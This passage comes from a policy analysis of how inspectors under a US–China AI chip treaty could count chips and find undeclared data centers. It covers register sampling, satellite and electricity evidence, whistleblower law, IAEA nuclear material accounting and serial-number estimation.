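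If the United States and China reached such an agreement, importers could benefit without taking part in the inspections. The treaty body could publish production totals that both governments had approved. Each government would have strong reason to challenge a figure from the other that was too low, so an importer such as Norway could trust these totals more than either government's own declaration. It would have less reason to trust them if the two countries had agreed to hide some of their chips from everyone else.

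## Finding undeclared data centers and counting the chips already installed

Factory inspectors can count only the chips that State B makes after the inspectors arrive, so someone also has to count the chips it already has. Even if the inspectors confirm that State B made 600,000 chips this year, the calculated closing stock of 1,250,000 is right only if State B began the year with the 1,000,000 chips it declared. If it began with 1,200,000, the calculated stock is 200,000 too low.

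Inspectors would first check that the chips are in the data centers State B lists. They would also have to look for data centers State B left off the list, which is much harder. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction between declared and undeclared computing. To rule out undeclared computing, they want inspectors to account for the use of every known AI data center and to make sure that nobody has a hidden one or a large number of chips scattered across many places.

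### Checking the chips on the list

State B's register lists 1,150,000 chips with their serial numbers and locations. Inspectors would not have to look at all of them. Scher and Thiergart suggest visiting the reported data centers and looking for a random sample of the chips that ought to be there. If a fraction *f* of the entries in the register is false, the chance that *n* random checks reveal at least one false entry is:

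1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose State B has moved 11,500 of the listed chips to a secret site, so 1 percent of the entries are false. Inspectors then have a 99 percent chance of finding the chip in its place on any single check. The chance that they find every chip in place over 300 checks is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so they have about a 95 percent chance of catching State B. If only 0.1 percent of the entries were false, they would need about 3,000 checks to have the same chance.

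The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of entries that are false and hardly at all on the length of the list. Inspectors can therefore sample a large stock with few more checks than a small one, but even 1 percent of a large stock is a lot of chips. A state with 10 million chips on its register could move 50,000 of them and still have a 22 percent chance of passing 300 checks. Inspectors should therefore decide how many missing chips they want to be able to detect, then calculate the number of checks from that. Detecting that 11,500 out of 10 million were missing would take about 2,600 checks.

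The formula also assumes that State B can't predict which chips the inspectors will choose, or move chips between sites during the count. Scher and Thiergart would add security cameras and perimeter controls if chips might move between visits. They also suggest keeping chips in fewer data centers, which need not change who owns or uses them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a timetable for this. States would register clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by the tenth day and clusters of 100 by the hundredth. They could leave the smallest clusters, of 16, until the second year.

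Sampling entries from the register tests only its correctness. State B's 100,000 hidden chips are not in the register, so inspectors could check all 1,150,000 entries and find every chip in its place. To test completeness, they could pick chips from the racks and look them up in the register. If the hidden chips were mixed in with the others, they would make up 8 percent of the total, and 36 random checks would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes random visits to data centers, partly to look for unregistered chips. But these visits could find hidden chips only in buildings that inspectors know about, and State B would be unlikely to keep them there.

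### What outsiders have found without a treaty

No treaty body has searched for hidden AI data centers, so the best public evidence comes from researchers who look for ordinary ones. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's figures to estimate how much of the world's AI computing power outsiders could trace. Their world total of 20.2 million chips is Epoch AI's figure for the number of H100-equivalents sold through 2025.

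Besides the 15.7 million traced to named companies, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to other owners, both small known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million with no known owner. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

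The limit may be less firm than it looks, because knowing which company owns a chip is not enough to know where it is. Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips, estimated at 660,000 H100-equivalents, from its Chinese total, and most of them are presumably still counted under other owners.

Researchers have found the actual buildings for a smaller share. Koopmanschap and Barten put it at 15 percent of the 20.2 million, but that figure was already out of date when their paper appeared. It seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which in late 2025 covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. The share has since risen quickly:

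| Date | Share of the world's AI computing power at sites Epoch AI had identified |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 15% |
| March 2026 | 26% |
| September 2026 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 46% |

The September figure, from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, covered 86 sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the December figure a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, which is too wide for the last two points of growth to mean much. Still, a small research group roughly tripled its coverage in about a year using mostly public sources, and an intelligence agency could presumably find more.

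But the owners were not hiding these data centers. Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an existing database, and looks for building permits only afterward. For example, after the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of Madison County and recognized buildings like ones they had already identified as Amazon's in Indiana. An inspector looking for State B's hidden chips might not know, as these researchers did, which county to search or what the buildings should look like.

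Permits are also less useful in some countries than in others. Many American local governments post them online, where an application may give the number of buildings and the size of each backup generator. Epoch AI, whose catalog consists mostly of American sites, notes that the rules on publishing permits vary widely around the world. An outsider can again learn more about American chips than about Chinese ones from public documents.

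### What satellite images can show

Satellite imagery depends less on the owner's openness and requires no government's permission. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of the data center's size. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

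To estimate the number of chips from a site's cooling, they estimate how much power the computers use and divide by the power each chip needs. They expect their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. A site that seems to hold 250,000 chips might therefore hold 350,000, an error as large as State B's 100,000 hidden chips.

Not knowing the type of chip adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that has about 170 megawatts of computing equipment and uses Huawei's Ascend chips. From satellite images and Huawei's disclosures, Epoch AI estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center by computing power, has 946 megawatts and about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 therefore has about two and a half times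 as much computing power per megawatt as the Huawei site, and an analyst who guessed the wrong type of chip could be wrong by that factor. Inspectors can use satellite images to decide where to go, but the images can't replace a count.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and may fail below that. Their evidence is a single test of Joshua Clymer's program for identifying data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. But a program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the threshold could be well under 10. Koopmanschap and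 Barten acknowledge that the test does not establish the smallest site anyone could detect, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

They have a physical argument as well. A data center for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor, but it gives off enough heat to need cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. Smaller data centers can use the same equipment as their neighbors:

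| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Time to train a model with 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | 4 months |

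The last column comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would prohibit larger training runs. A site with 1,000 H100s could break that rule in less than two weeks, and it would probably be indistinguishable from a supermarket in a satellite image. The draft requires states to register clusters about 600 times smaller than those Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect.

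Some sites above the 10-megawatt threshold could also be missed. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, although one can house tens of thousands of chips. It expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that a state was deliberately hiding, though they consider 100,000 difficult to conceal.

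Searching a whole country would also produce false alarms. Suppose State B has 200,000 buildings of about the right size, and a program wrongly flags 1 percent of them. Analysts would have to rule out 2,000 ordinary buildings before they could be confident about the rest.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missiles. In their 1972 arms control agreements, each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or use deliberate concealment to prevent the other from checking compliance. A chip treaty could include the same promises. Concealing a site would then be a violation in itself, and other states could object without first proving what was inside.

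Confirming that a suspected building is a data center ultimately requires someone to go inside. Scher and colleagues expect a visitor to recognize a large data center immediately from the racks and cooling equipment, but State B would have to let the visitor in. The Chemical Weapons Convention has let members demand short-notice inspections of suspicious sites since 1997, but no government did so in the convention's first 25 years. States may hesitate to accuse one another based on a photograph, especially if the accused state can demand an inspection in return.

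### Electricity records

A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night. An inspector with a power company's records could pick out customers with a large, steady load. Scher and colleagues think states would share this information more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

The records would identify only possible data centers, because aluminum smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories can also have large, steady loads. The US government has also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which can draw as much as 500 megawatts. For comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every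 aluminum smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data center. This might be practical for smelters because there are not many of them, but not for sites that draw 100 kilowatts, because millions of American businesses use about that much.

Power companies are also under the control of the state that inspectors want to check. China's main grid companies belong to the government, so their records would be hardly better evidence than SMIC's production figures. The United States has more utilities, and many are private, but the US government could try to classify the records of a secret site. Grid records also miss electricity that data centers generate for themselves, and American developers are increasingly generating their own to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

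Electricity records are more useful when combined with satellite images. A building that looks like an ordinary warehouse but draws 10 megawatts would deserve a visit, and so would one with rows of chillers but a very small electricity bill.

### Employees who know about hidden chips

People who build or run a hidden data center may know things about it that photographs don't show. Scher and colleagues list researchers, equipment sellers and cooling technicians among those who might talk, and expect a secret project to involve many people even if its work is carefully divided. Unlike a satellite, an employee can reveal a small site as easily as a large one. But a small site has fewer employees, so it is less likely that any of them will come forward.

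Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protection for whistleblowers. Current law in the United States and China offers little protection to someone who wants to tell a foreign inspector about a government's hidden chips.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects employees of leading AI developers who work on safety and report catastrophic risks to the authorities. Neither law fits a government's secret stock of chips well. If the stock is classified, federal employees and contractors can complain to an inspector general or, in some cases, to the intelligence committees in Congress, but giving classified information to a treaty body without permission could be a crime under the Espionage Act. The protected channels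 are all within the same government, though members of Congress might well object if they learned the president was breaking a treaty.

Chinese law gives citizens the right to report crimes and official misconduct to the Chinese authorities, and it forbids retaliation for doing so. But an engineer at SMIC who gave production figures to a foreign inspector could face many years in prison. In 2023 China broadened its counterespionage law to cover documents and data related to national security, even if they are not state secrets.

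A treaty could require both countries to change these laws. Baker and colleagues suggest programs in which employees would privately report violations of the agreement and nothing else, which might make governments less afraid of losing other secrets. Scher and colleagues want national leaders to describe reporting as a patriotic duty. Both ideas could help against a company or a ministry that hides chips on its own initiative. If State B's leaders ordered the hiding, they would have little reason to encourage reports, and employees might not believe their promises of protection.

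Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of it to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. Outside experts concluded from them that Israel had many more nuclear weapons than they had thought. Israeli agents seized him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. His case shows how much one employee can reveal, but his punishment is unlikely to encourage others to come forward.

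### What nuclear inspectors do when the figures don't match

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience in comparing a stock with its records. Each plant must count and measure its nuclear material and send the IAEA a list. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the list gives the type, form, quantity and location of everything in the plant. The inspectors compare it with their own measurements and calculate the "material unaccounted for":

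material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

The first three terms give the amount of material the plant should have, and the last is the amount people found there. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the gap between the two is almost never zero, because scales and samples are slightly inaccurate and some material sticks to pipes and tanks. Inspectors ask whether the gap is larger than measurement errors would normally produce. If it is, they investigate, but the gap alone doesn't prove that anyone took the material.

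The errors can be large. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1 percent measurement error could leave 80 kilograms unaccounted for, enough for ten bombs. In 2003 Japanese officials said that a plant at Tokai had recovered about 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than they had calculated, a shortfall of about 3 percent. They later reduced the gap to 59 kilograms, mainly because more plutonium had gone into waste or decayed than they had assumed. Nobody found evidence that Japan had diverted any of it.

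Fuel for most power reactors is easier to check because it comes in sealed, numbered assemblies. Inspectors can count the assemblies, and the material unaccounted for should be zero.

### Reconstructing South Africa's past production

The IAEA had a harder task in South Africa, where it had to check nuclear material that the government had made in secret before inspectors arrived. A plant at Valindaba had enriched uranium from the 1970s until it closed in 1990. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its stock that autumn. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built and then dismantled six nuclear weapons.

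Inspectors reconstructed the plant's output from its operating records and from the waste it left behind. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235, the kind that bombs need, but does not create or destroy it. So whatever went into the plant must have come out in either the product or the waste:

uranium-235 in product = uranium-235 fed in − uranium-235 left in waste

Suppose a plant used 100,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 710 kilograms of uranium-235. If the waste still contains 460 kilograms of uranium-235, the product should contain 250. If the owner declares only 200, inspectors have good reason to look for the other 50. But the result is sensitive to errors in measuring the waste. If inspectors underestimated the uranium-235 in the waste by 5 percent, they would overestimate the amount in the product by 23 kilograms, which is nearly the amount the IAEA treats as enough for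 a uranium bomb.

South Africa's figures did not balance at first. Its officials gave the inspectors more records and let them visit any site they asked to, including former weapons buildings. In September 1993, after almost two years, the IAEA concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. The finding did not prove that the declaration was exact to the kilogram, but it persuaded other governments, partly because South Africa had already given up its weapons and seemed to have little reason to keep any material back.

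In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea said that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA's samples showed that it had done so more than once, but not how much plutonium it had made. When inspectors asked to visit two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. Similar methods had worked in South Africa because the government helped. Without that help in North Korea, inspectors could not establish a reliable figure.

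### Counting chips that have numbers

State B's old chips would leave less physical evidence than South Africa's uranium. Factories do not produce a fixed amount of waste for each working chip, and estimates based on parts and machines give only a rough maximum for the number of chips made. But chips have serial numbers, which can reveal more than the identity of a single chip.

During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If a factory numbers its products in order from 1, and inspectors see *k* of them at random, the highest of which is *m*, a good estimate of the total is:

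total = m + m/k − 1

The statisticians estimated that Germany made 327 tanks in August 1942. Conventional intelligence had estimated 1,550, and German records later showed that the number was 342. If inspectors in State B looked at 99 chips of one model and the highest serial number was 990,000, they could estimate that State B had made about a million. This would work only for models with consecutive serial numbers, and only for chips that State B made before it had a reason to number some of them separately.

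Once inspectors have a trustworthy list of chips, they can count them individually, as they do reactor fuel, instead of weighing them like plutonium powder. Chips also don't leave residue in pipes as the powder does, so the number unaccounted for should be zero. If it isn't, the error is in the records. A company may have sold a server without updating the register, or thrown out broken chips without getting a certificate. Measurement errors often cancel out over many measurements, but missing records usually don't. Inspectors would at least have each missing chip's serial number and last known owner, and nobody has comparable information for 59 kilograms of unaccounted-for plutonium.

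Aarne and Petrie think that a census of existing chips could find nearly all of them fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own most of them and already keep records for export controls. But they acknowledge that perfect coverage would be very difficult, and that governments might get companies to falsify their records. Krawec is less optimistic about the near term, and rates detailed hardware lists for data centers as unlikely in that period because no international body has the power to demand them.

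Even a good census could leave many chips unaccounted for in a country with a large stock. If a state owns 10 million chips, a 5 percent error in its records would amount to 500,000 chips, five times as many as State B hid in a year. For an importer with 20,000 chips, the same percentage error would amount to 1,000.

The United States probably has more than 10 million H100-equivalents, so this problem would affect it more than any other country. A 5 percent gap in its records would equal almost half the entire stock that Epoch AI attributed to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. American officials might sincerely blame the gap on paperwork errors, but Chinese officials could not tell whether they were right.

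The uncertainty should shrink over time if inspectors also count chips at the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that when every new chip goes to a monitored site, states need to search for hidden chips only at the start of an agreement, because nobody can add to a hidden stock afterward. Any chips still missing would gradually wear out. If inspectors stayed out of the factories, State B could replace its hidden chips as they failed, and the search would have to continue as long as the treaty lasted.
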